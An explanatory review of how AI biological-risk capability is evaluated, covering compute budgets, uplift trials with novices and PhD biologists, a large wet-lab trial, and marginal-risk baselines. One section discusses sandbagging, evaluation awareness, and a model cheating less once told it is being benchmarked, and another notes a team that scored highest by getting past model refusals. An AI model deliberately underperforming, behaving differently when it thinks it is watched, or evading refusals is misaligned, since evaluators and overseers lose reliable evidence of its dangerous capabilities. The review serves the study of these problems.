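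Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 worried that the model could have done better with more resources. They priced one million tokens at $50 and a suitable scientist's time at about $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people it was compared with had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. In pay alone, two to three hours of a scientist's time would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times the price of the tokens. The reviewers don't explain how they reached their lower range of 2 to 10, so it is best read as a rough judgement. They also said they couldn't be certain the test had underestimated the model.

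Anthropic's limits gave the model and the job applicants roughly equal hours, and Opus 5 had the same allowance, so the two models can be compared. But equal hours and equal spending aren't what matters most for CB-2, which concerns a team with millions of dollars. Such a team would be unlikely to stop at $50 if another $5,000 might produce a better design. Testing under these limits shows how the model compares with skilled people under time pressure, but not how far it could get for someone determined to use it.

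The reviewers asked Anthropic to increase the computing budget, publish how the score changes with it, or justify the current level. Publishing scores at several budgets would be the most informative. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model scores 0.60 with one million tokens, 0.70 with four million and 0.70 with sixteen million. More tokens would then seem unlikely to help much, though a better method still might. If the score were 0.80 at sixteen million and still rising, every published score would be only a lower limit on what the model can do. At the reviewers' price, eight attempts with sixteen million tokens each would cost $6,400, much less than a trial with human participants.

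Anthropic has published something close to this. In a second version of the task, models had 24 hours and two million tokens, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But the models also received eight graded reports from another model's earlier attempts, with instructions to improve on them, so the gains could have come from the reports, the larger budget or both. A third version with the larger budget and no reports would have separated the two effects.

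A higher score would probably not have reversed the decision on CB-2. The reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 is unlikely to cross that threshold, and Anthropic based most of its case on exercises with people, where the model's judgement and ideas fell short. The budget will matter more for a later model if those weaknesses shrink and Anthropic has to rely more on the automated tests.

### Models that hold back on purpose

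More time and better tools help only if the model is trying to do well. A model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and the result would look like a lack of ability. On the VCT, a model could do this without an elaborate plan by missing a few extra questions, and no single wrong answer would look suspicious.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats sandbagging mainly as a danger in research, where a model with aims its developers didn't intend might quietly do poor work on safety. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that catastrophic harm from widespread sandbagging is likely to be mitigated. It lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than it believes.

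Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarises the evidence that models have weak covert capabilities. In tests, they were bad at reasoning opaquely, leaving things out of their written reasoning and disguising their actions. Mowshowitz thinks the conclusion is probably true for now, but objects that a model with strong covert abilities might recognise these tests too. This is a serious difficulty, because the tests are only good evidence if models aren't hiding their abilities during them. Mowshowitz also agrees that conscious sandbagging would probably come to light over time, but is less confident that underperformance caused by a lack of motivation would. A model could underperform in this way without writing down a plan to fail.

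METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had already raised the problem in an outside review of Anthropic's earlier report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. It mostly agreed with Anthropic, but warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the assessment of whether it had unintended aims. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

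Evaluation awareness appears to be increasing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in 43% of its behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic counted an audit only if the model's internal activity linked the awareness to a concrete choice. Cheema criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, the effect in those audits could be anything from a trivial adjustment to a serious distortion.

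Experiments on other kinds of behaviour suggest that what a model thinks a test is for may matter more than whether it knows it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. The models succeeded less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct purpose shifted its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted the rate substantially in the other.

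In a smaller experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, since the added line hinted at what the test was measuring. It comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

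None of these experiments measured biological ability, so none shows a model deliberately failing a biology test, but they suggest a way to check for it. A model might interpret a difficult virology question as a test of its knowledge or as a test of whether it will help with something dangerous, and might answer less fully in the second case. Testers could give the same questions to a version of the model without safeguards, vary the stated purpose, and compare the scores. A large difference would show that the ordinary score is unreliable. Finding no difference would be somewhat reassuring, though a model that held back regardless of the stated purpose would also pass this check.

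### What a report needs to disclose

Readers can't judge a claim that a model is unable to do something unless they know how hard the testers tried. A report on a biological-risk evaluation should therefore state at least the following:

- which variant produced each score, and how that variant differs from the released model
- how many questions the model refused, and the score with refusals counted as zero as well as left out
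- the tools, prompts, reasoning settings, time and tokens that the model had, and whether its score was still rising at the largest budget
- the number of attempts, and whether the published figure is the average or the best
- what advice the developer gave, and whether the testers followed it
- any sign that the model recognised the test, and any check on whether this changed its answers

Testers also need to draw out what the human experts used for comparison can do. Zhang et al. report that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question on tests such as the VCT and couldn't consult colleagues. More time and help from colleagues might have raised their scores, just as a larger budget might raise a model's.

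Outside testers also need to say what they couldn't examine. SecureBio commits in its published principles to saying publicly when it believes it had too little access to assess some aspect of a model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give a good example in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. They explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, that their review was relatively lightweight, and that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

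## What do trials with people working on paper show?

Uplift trials study the person using the model as well as the model itself. In most of them so far, participants have worked on paper, answering questions or writing a plan for graders to score. Paper trials are much cheaper than laboratory work, and they let testers study tasks that would be too dangerous to carry out.

### How a trial works

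The organisers recruit people who resemble the person in the threat model. They give some participants an AI model and put the rest in a control group, preferably at random, so that any difference in ability between the groups is due to chance. These differences mostly even out with a hundred people in each group, but with six, one person who has done similar work can shift the average a lot. Some organisers instead have everyone do some tasks with a model and others without. This removes differences between people from the comparison, but participants may use what they learned from the model in the tasks they do without it.

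Both groups get the same kind of task and the same time limit, which has ranged from five hours in one recent trial to 80 hours per person in one from 2024. A short limit can hide uplift if people need time to learn how to use the model. It can also exaggerate uplift if the control group would have found the same information with more time.

Graders should score the work without knowing who had a model, but this is hard to ensure. In the novice trial by Zhang and colleagues, answers written with models were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists, so an attentive grader might often have guessed who had one. Such guesses matter little when there is an answer key, but more when an expert is judging a long plan. Participants always know whether they have a model, and those without one may give up sooner.

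Keeping models away from the control group has also become difficult, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. Zhang and colleagues had the control group use the plain "Web" tab and logged all model use on their platform, but they couldn't rule out that someone used a model elsewhere.

### Three times better than what?

Organisers report the result as a difference between the groups or as a ratio, and a ratio means very little without the starting level. In a hypothetical trial, a model that triples novices' chance of writing a workable plan could raise it from 0.1% to 0.3%, in which case nearly all of them would still fail, or from 30% to 90%, in which case nearly all would succeed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this with causes of death. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks,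 because heart attacks kill far more people.

In the best-known result in this field, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than controls, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The controls were right about 5% of the time, so their odds were 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or being right about 18% of the time (the published figure is "over 17%"). Accuracy therefore rose by 12 to 13 percentage points, or a factor of about three and a half, and the novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong. If the controls had been right 50% of the time, the same odds ratio would have put the novices with models at 81%.

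The 95% interval around 4.16 runs from 2.63 to 6.87. Someone who starts at 5% would end up between 12% and 27%, so even the low end is a real improvement.

### What novices gained

The trial had two groups of novices. Ten people without a technical background, with degrees in subjects such as English, sociology and film, worked through six sets of written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on two sets of longer coding tasks, each person either with models or without, and usually on a single task. They had up to 13 hours for the longest task. Participants with models could consult several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare the answers.

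Novices with models did better on seven of the eight task sets. These are some of the average scores:

| Task set | Internet only | With models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| ABC-Bench, one DNA-design task | 16.7% | 77.8% | none given |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | none given |

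In the first three rows, the models multiplied scores by similar amounts, between 4.0 and 5.4, but the gains range from 23 to 61 percentage points. The ratios alone don't show that most novices failed the DNA-design task without the model and passed it with the model's help.

Four of the task sets had expert baselines, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them. On the fourth, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%. The novices, who included people with degrees in film and creative writing, outscored virologists on virology. But they had up to an hour and a half for each question on these tests, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. With as much time, and especially with a model too, the experts might have outscored the novices.

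Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. They scored 49.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, almost twice the novices' score, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills, where the novices scored 42.2%. The novices could have raised their scores by copying a good model's answers. Instead, most tried to check the answers, and about half were unsure what to do when the models gave different answers. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

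When participants with models were completely confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, so a novice with real plans would not necessarily be right to trust the model. A confident mistake could ruin every later step of a long laboratory procedure, whereas on a test it affects only one question.

The novices did beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, scoring 27.8% against its 21.1%. People and models may really have achieved more together here, but a few participants found questions from the test posted online, and the organisers stopped collecting data on it early.

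The evidence that models help novices answer difficult biology questions is strong, because the effect is large and appears on very different tests. The evidence is weaker for novices in general, because all the results on written questions come from the same ten people, and some participants in the trial already had experience evaluating models or writing prompts. Participants received hourly pay with no bonus for good answers, which gave them little reason to cheat but also little reason to keep trying without a model.

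Long-Form Virology, the only set of tasks that showed no uplift, is poor evidence that models don't help with such work. The organisers gave every participant the key scientific paper, so the control group already had what a model would have been most useful for finding. In one part of it, they also accidentally left out an instruction that mattered for three of the ten grading criteria.

A more basic limitation is that experts wrote the questions. Zhang and colleagues have shown that beginners with a model can answer many of the questions they are given, but a beginner alone with a failed experiment would first have to notice what was odd and describe it well enough for the model to help.

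### The null results of 2024

Two years earlier, the first sizeable trials had found that access to language models made almost no difference. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had 36 people work in small teams on plans for a hypothetical attack. The teams had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per person, and used either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. In its summary of the study, RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk".

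The scores rated each plan's viability on a nine-point scale. According to AI CERTs, a certification company that summarised the study, plans made with models scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans made without them. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. Compared with plans made using the internet alone, plans scored slightly higher with one of the two models and slightly lower with the other.

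OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports on a larger group of 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one college biology course. They answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, some with the internet alone and others with GPT-4 as well. OpenAI had the answers scored for accuracy on a ten-point scale. GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive.

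Despite its null result, the trial could have missed an effect large enough to matter. Suppose that OpenAI split the 50 experts evenly and that individual scores typically varied by about two points around the average. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would then be about 1.1 points either way. A measured gain of 0.88 would be compatible with no effect, but also with a gain of two points out of ten, which would be worrying.

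RAND's result is also ambiguous because its teams used public versions of the models, which refused some requests. The study may therefore have measured the models' safeguards as much as their knowledge. AI CERTs reports that the highest score went to an additional team that focused on getting past refusals. This fits that possibility, but it was only one team and may have done well for other reasons. OpenAI avoided part of this problem by giving its experts a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards.

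The 2024 results are consistent with the later ones, because models were much better by 2025 and the tasks were different. Zhang and colleagues mostly asked questions with definite answers, where a good model can raise scores directly. A plan for a whole attack has many parts that graders have to judge together, so a moderate improvement in some of them can be hard to distinguish from random variation in the scores.

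### Writing the whole protocol

Anthropic's trials combine the long task with more exact scoring. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs but no weapons or biodefence experience had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol involving a difficult but well-documented virus. Graders used a 96-point scheme with 18 "critical failures", any one of which would make the procedure fail.

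Six people wrote protocols with only the internet, ten with Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve with a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview. The protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only control group. Even the best protocol had two critical failures.

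Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if the average fell below 1.8 critical failures, or 10% of the possible 18. If each failure were equally likely and independent of the others, an average of 1.8 would leave about 15% of protocols with no critical failures (0.9¹⁸), and an average of 4.3 would leave fewer than 1%. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the weaker protocols, so these percentages are rough, but they show why a large improvement in the average may barely change the number of protocols that could work. Still, someone who can recognise and repair mistakes at the bench has less to repair when there are four than when there are seven. Anthropic also warns that even after a perfect score, a large gap would remain between the protocol and its execution.

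The groups were too small to measure small differences reliably. In an earlier trial, ten people with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than the group with the newer Opus 4.6. The newer model may have been less helpful, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and a difference of one failure between two groups of ten could easily be due to chance.

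The size of the uplift in the trial is unclear because the control group's overall score appears only in a chart, without a printed figure. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, gives the score as 0.27, while other readers have put it at 0.37. They may be reading scores for different groups, since Anthropic also included results from the earlier trial, which had its own control group of eleven. A score of 0.64 with the model would be 2.4 times the lower figure but only 1.7 times the higher one.

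Anthropic also ran the model five times as an agent, with no biologist involved, and these runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the PhD biologists working with the model. As in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, adding a person didn't noticeably improve on the model alone. If this pattern holds, a developer could use a few cheap agentic runs to predict a trial's result, and save the trials for cases where the user's contribution is in doubt.

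In a second trial, ten biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours to develop a catastrophic scenario with Mythos Preview. Anthropic would have counted even a single plan as notable if graders judged it credible and substantially improved by the model, and if the results stood out from those of earlier models. No plan met that standard. This trial's criterion was the best individual plan, whereas the first trial used an average. The best plan seems to be a closer measure of the real danger, since one capable attacker is enough, but it depends more on luck and on the number of participants. A trial with a hundred participants would probably produce a better top plan than a trial with ten, even with the same model.

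### The internet or the last model?

All these trials measured uplift against people without a modern AI model. Before releasing the weights of its Beam model in November 2026, the American AI company Reflection instead compared Beam with Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone could already download.

The trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* had 20 participants with no scientific education and at most an undergraduate degree. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Both models had aliases, so participants didn't know which one they were using. This blinding is possible only when both groups have a model. Participants had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus, using only their assigned model for information. An expert scored the plans on 14 elements and on how far each plan got through the necessary sequence of steps.

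The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero, so the median was zero in both groups. Most of the difference between the averages comes from one person with Kimi K3 who scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection acknowledges that the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

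Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial had no internet-only group, so it didn't directly measure uplift over the internet. Still, the typical participant scored zero after five hours with either model, which is no improvement over any baseline. The one score of 56 is harder to reconcile with Reflection's conclusion, and ten participants are too few to show that no novice could do the same with Beam. If a quarter of all novices could, a group of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time.

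Refusals may also have contributed to Beam's low average. On SecureBio's BioTIER test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. If the version in the trial behaved like the released one, some participants may have scored zero because Beam refused to help. Since an attacker can try to remove refusals from a model with published weights, a trial of a version without safeguards would have been more informative.

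### When is the marginal comparison fair?

Reflection used the trial to help judge marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to what already exists. The reasoning is that withholding a new model protects nobody if an attacker can already download something just as good. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports this approach for models with published weights and notes that most evaluations still lack a comparison with what is already available. Biologists sometimes reason similarly that when several laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds relatively little risk.

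A fixed baseline can also be unfair to a cautious developer. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, points out that such a baseline could hold back companies that respect it while others carry on with weaker safeguards. The report also warns that a baseline that isn't fixed may allow "risk creep".

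Risk creep can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose that each new model helps an attacker 10% more than the best one before it, and that every developer considers 10% acceptable. After ten steps, the latest model helps about 2.6 times as much as the one before the first step (1.1¹⁰). *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* adds that competition speeds this up, because ten companies that each raise the risk by 1% in a month together raise it by 10%. That is right if each company builds on the previous one's increase, but if all ten release equally capable models at once, an attacker who needs only the best model is just 1% better off.

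Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six leading companies had safety policies that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models as a baseline. They warn that a company may overestimate its competitor's model or overlook some of that model's safeguards, and then wrongly relax its own safeguards. They also warn that an attacker might combine two models with different strengths and get further than with either one. They add that an aviation company would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

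Published weights make the problem worse because nobody can take them back, so each release permanently raises the baseline for the next. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging such releases only by comparison with earlier ones, which it calls a "slippery slope". Comparison with a closed model is also a weak justification for publishing weights, since the closed model's developer could still withdraw it or strengthen its safeguards.

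The marginal comparison answers a legitimate question, whether withholding this model would make people safer. It is fair when the same attacker could get the older model and would face no more trouble from its safeguards, and when the trial is precise enough to detect a difference that matters. The Beam trial meets the first condition reasonably well and fails the second. But the comparison cannot show that the existing level of risk is acceptable, because a finding that Beam is no worse than Kimi K3 would not be reassuring if Kimi K3 were dangerous.

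A trial with three groups could answer both questions. In an invented example, people average 10 points with the internet alone, 40 with the best model already available and 42 with the new one. The new model adds only 2 points to what people can already do with the existing model, so blocking it would achieve little. But its total uplift over the internet alone is 32 points, which might justify better screening of DNA orders or stronger safeguards across the industry. A trial with only the last two groups would measure the 2-point difference but not the 32-point uplift. Adding an internet-only group of ten to the Beam trial would have required 50% more participants and little else.

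### Novices or trained people?

Researchers also disagree about whom to recruit, depending on where they think the danger would first appear. Reflection studied people with no scientific education, while Anthropic studied biologists with PhDs.

One reason to focus on novices is that there are so many of them. Very few people have advanced training in virology, and those who do could already cause harm without AI. For everyone else, a lack of expertise is one of the main obstacles, and a model that removes it could turn a huge number of people into potential attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) accordingly centres its members' shared threshold on models that significantly enable non-experts. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude from their trial that the pool of people with access to rare knowledge is growing. Even a tiny chance of success for each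 person could matter if enough people tried.

Those who prefer to study trained people reply that novices will be the last to become dangerous, because they need help with nearly everything. A biologist may need help with only one or two steps and can recognise bad advice. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the experts gained more than three times as many points as the students, although neither gain was conclusive. Anthropic says the abilities of Mythos 5 "rapidly diminished" when users steered it badly. In an exercise with that model on a harmless plant-disease problem, two-person teams of general biologists did better overall than teams of plant-disease specialists. Anthropic counted this among its strongest evidence that the model might be near CB-2, since it suggests that the model can make up for missing specialist knowledge. But the general biologists also had PhDs, so the exercise did not test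 people without scientific training.

Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, which would be a reason to study novices. But one of them cautioned that people may simply be worse at spotting errors outside their own field, which would make the model seem more helpful there than it is.

The two sides can agree about every trial result and still disagree about the risk. Suppose 1,000 novices and 10 trained biologists want to carry out an attack. A model raises each novice's chance of success from zero to 0.1%, and each biologist's from 1% to 11%. Each change adds one expected successful attack. Which group adds more risk therefore depends on how many people in each intend to attack, which no uplift trial measures.

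On the same numbers, trials with trained participants give better early warning. The chance that at least one participant would succeed with the model is only 2% in a trial of 20 novices, compared with 90% in a trial of 20 biologists. The novice trial would almost certainly look reassuring, even though novices accounted for half of the added risk. Partial scores help somewhat because they can register progress before anyone succeeds, but in the Beam trial nearly all of these were zero too.

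A trial in which trained people fail also gives testers some reassurance about novices, because people with less training are unlikely to write a complete protocol if biologists with PhDs and a model cannot. But 20 novices scoring close to zero are almost no evidence about what a biologist could do. Trained participants are therefore the better choice for a developer that can run only one small trial. Novices become more informative once trained people start to succeed, because the developer then needs to know how little training is enough.

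The recent trials tested people with either less or more scientific training than the person in Anthropic's CB-1 definition, who might have an undergraduate science degree. Reflection's participants and the ten who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions had less, and Anthropic's protocol writers had much more. OpenAI's students came closest, but they used GPT-4. Repeating OpenAI's design with a current model, giving students and PhD biologists the same task and including a control group for each, would show how uplift changes with training.

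## What do tests in a real laboratory add?

A laboratory trial ends with a physical result, such as living or dead cells, whereas the graders of a paper trial have to guess whether a plan would have worked. A laboratory trial also covers what people do between reading advice and getting a result: choosing materials, handling equipment, noticing problems and trying again. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection lists tacit knowledge, laboratory skill and troubleshooting among the things its paper trial does not capture.

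### 153 novices, eight weeks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial so far, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from a biological field, so they were closer to the person in Anthropic's CB-1 definition than the participants in the recent paper trials were.

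The organisers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers switched on, so a poor result is less likely to reflect blocked requests. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using language models before learning which group they were in.

The five tasks were micropipetting (measuring out very small volumes), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed a core series that models the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The organisers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so participants never carried one project from beginning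 to end.

Active Site took unusual care to prevent bias. It registered the main outcome before the trial began, and the plan for analysing the data before anyone on the team knew who had used a model. Two coordinators collected the samples and shuffled them so that the staff who assessed them couldn't tell which group they came from. The organisers lowered the threshold for success on one task after the trial had ended, but before learning who was in which group. Some of the money came from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members had an obvious interest in the result. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the blinding would have made it hard for anyone to influence the outcome.

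Only nine people completed the core sequence, 4 of the 77 with models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). In its plain-language summary of the trial, Active Site gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |

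The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, at 68.8% with models and 55.3% without. If models made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least that large about 6% of the time. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks this way, and four independent tests would produce at least one result this unlikely about 22% of the time by chance (1 − 0.94⁴).

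Some further evidence suggests that the models did help with cell culture. People with models succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference. Excluding people who dropped out can distort a comparison if they left for reasons connected with having a model, but the two groups lost almost the same number, 13 and 12.

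Hong and colleagues also divided the later tasks into smaller steps. On 21 of the 22 steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with language models. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to carry through. In a statistical model that counted only the furthest step each person reached, the probability that language models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

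### Why the trial could have missed a large effect

Active Site planned its trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. If those rates were right, a trial with about 75 people in each group would have had a statistical power of 90%, meaning a 90% chance of finding a significant difference.

The planners expected 53% of participants without a model to succeed at cell culture, and 55% did. They also expected 58.5% to succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but only 18% and 12% did. On their assumptions, about 14 people without models and 31 with them would have completed the whole sequence, but only five without models and four with them did.

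When so few people succeed, one or two lucky participants can reverse the result. If five people succeed without a model, about 13 have to succeed with one for the difference to be significant under the test that Hong and colleagues used. If models doubled the odds of success, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12.3%, or nine or ten people out of 77, which would usually be too few. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

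A trial would need roughly 440 people in each group, almost six times as many as Active Site had, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from such a low starting point. An easier task would require fewer people. If half of the people without AI could succeed, a trial with 153 participants would have nearly a 70% chance of detecting the same doubling. But a task that half of all beginners can do without AI is probably not the one that stops them from making a weapon.

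### What the result does exclude

"No significant effect" means only that the data are compatible with no effect, and they may also be compatible with a large one. For the core sequence, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

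The trial is more informative about the absolute gain. A standard calculation from the same counts gives a range from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7. The planners had assumed a gain of 21.6 points, which is far above this range. With these models and under these conditions, access to AI did not enable a large share of novices to complete the sequence.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimate that people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The probability of any improvement is about 86%. For the core sequence, the same method gives 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Language models probably helped a little, but they may not have helped at all, and it is very unlikely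 that they tripled the chance of success.

The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered one. It also treats the five tasks as examples of one kind of work, which is debatable because models seemed to help with cell culture but not with cloning.

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of lab participants would complete the core sequence without AI models and 27% with them.

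The trial rules out the 15-point gain that these forecasts imply, but not the ratio, since a 2.25-fold increase in success (27 ÷ 12) is within the interval. The forecasters clearly overestimated how well novices would do, with or without AI. The virologists were the furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, yet the ratio between their two figures, 1.33, is the closest of any group's to the estimate Hong and colleagues reached by combining the tasks.

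The forecasters had also estimated the probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, they gave a median of 0.7%. So they saw the trial as relevant to the danger, but thought that even a fivefold effect in the laboratory would only raise the probability to about double their original estimate.

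### Where the participants went wrong

In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models of the same generation had made novices far more accurate on written and computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts the two trials and suggests uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The contrast alone does not show that the models gave good advice which the novices were too clumsy to use.

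In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND, checked this against participants' laboratory notebooks and transcripts of their conversations with the models to work out what had happened in the cloning task. Before starting work at the bench, participants had to make some planning decisions. They could make these entirely at a computer, so one would expect a language model to be most useful here.

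| Stage of the cloning task | Participants with models |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used suitable materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 of the 60 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 41%. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the correct materials, which implied a success rate of 21%, with nearly four in five people with a sound plan failing at the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right, and the notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones.

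Rodriguez and colleagues are right to say only that the success rate at the bench could be "as high as" 41%. People who planned well may also have been more careful in their lab work, in which case the 31 who planned less well would have done worse even with a perfect plan. The sample of 29 people is also small, so the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

Even so, the correction changes what to expect from better models. Suppose a model had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded at cloning. That would be about 25 people, or 32% of the whole group, compared with 18% of those who used the internet alone. The success rate would have been more than three-quarters higher without any improvement in manual skill.

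Rodriguez and colleagues report that newer models avoid several of the mistakes that mattered. The 2026 models also handle badly written prompts much better than the mid-2025 models did. The researchers conclude that future trials could find more uplift, which seems likely. But a newer model's better answer to an old question doesn't show what the person who asked it would have done with that answer. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial often had a correct answer but submitted a different one.

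### Why did the models help so little?

The traditional explanation is that laboratory technique depends on tacit knowledge, which a text-based model might be unable to teach, just as a manual can't teach someone to ride a bicycle. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that written advice didn't. Of the 29 people who had a workable cloning plan, 17 still failed.

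But the trial's results suggest that tacit knowledge is not the main obstacle. Models seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends heavily on tacit knowledge. It requires sterile technique and the ability to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people usually learn from a mentor. Even so, more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at it. Models were no help overall with cloning, where many participants failed at a stage they could have completed at a desk.

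Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on people's lack of laboratory experience, because misuse might require only foundational skills. The trial partly supports them. Inexperience did little to stop people from learning to culture cells, which most did within eight weeks. It was a much stronger obstacle to completing everything, which only about 6% did. Success was also concentrated in a few people. Of the nine in the internet-only group who succeeded at virus production, five had also succeeded at cloning, compared with the fewer than two expected if success at the two tasks were unrelated. Threat models should focus on these people, whose success is hidden by an average.

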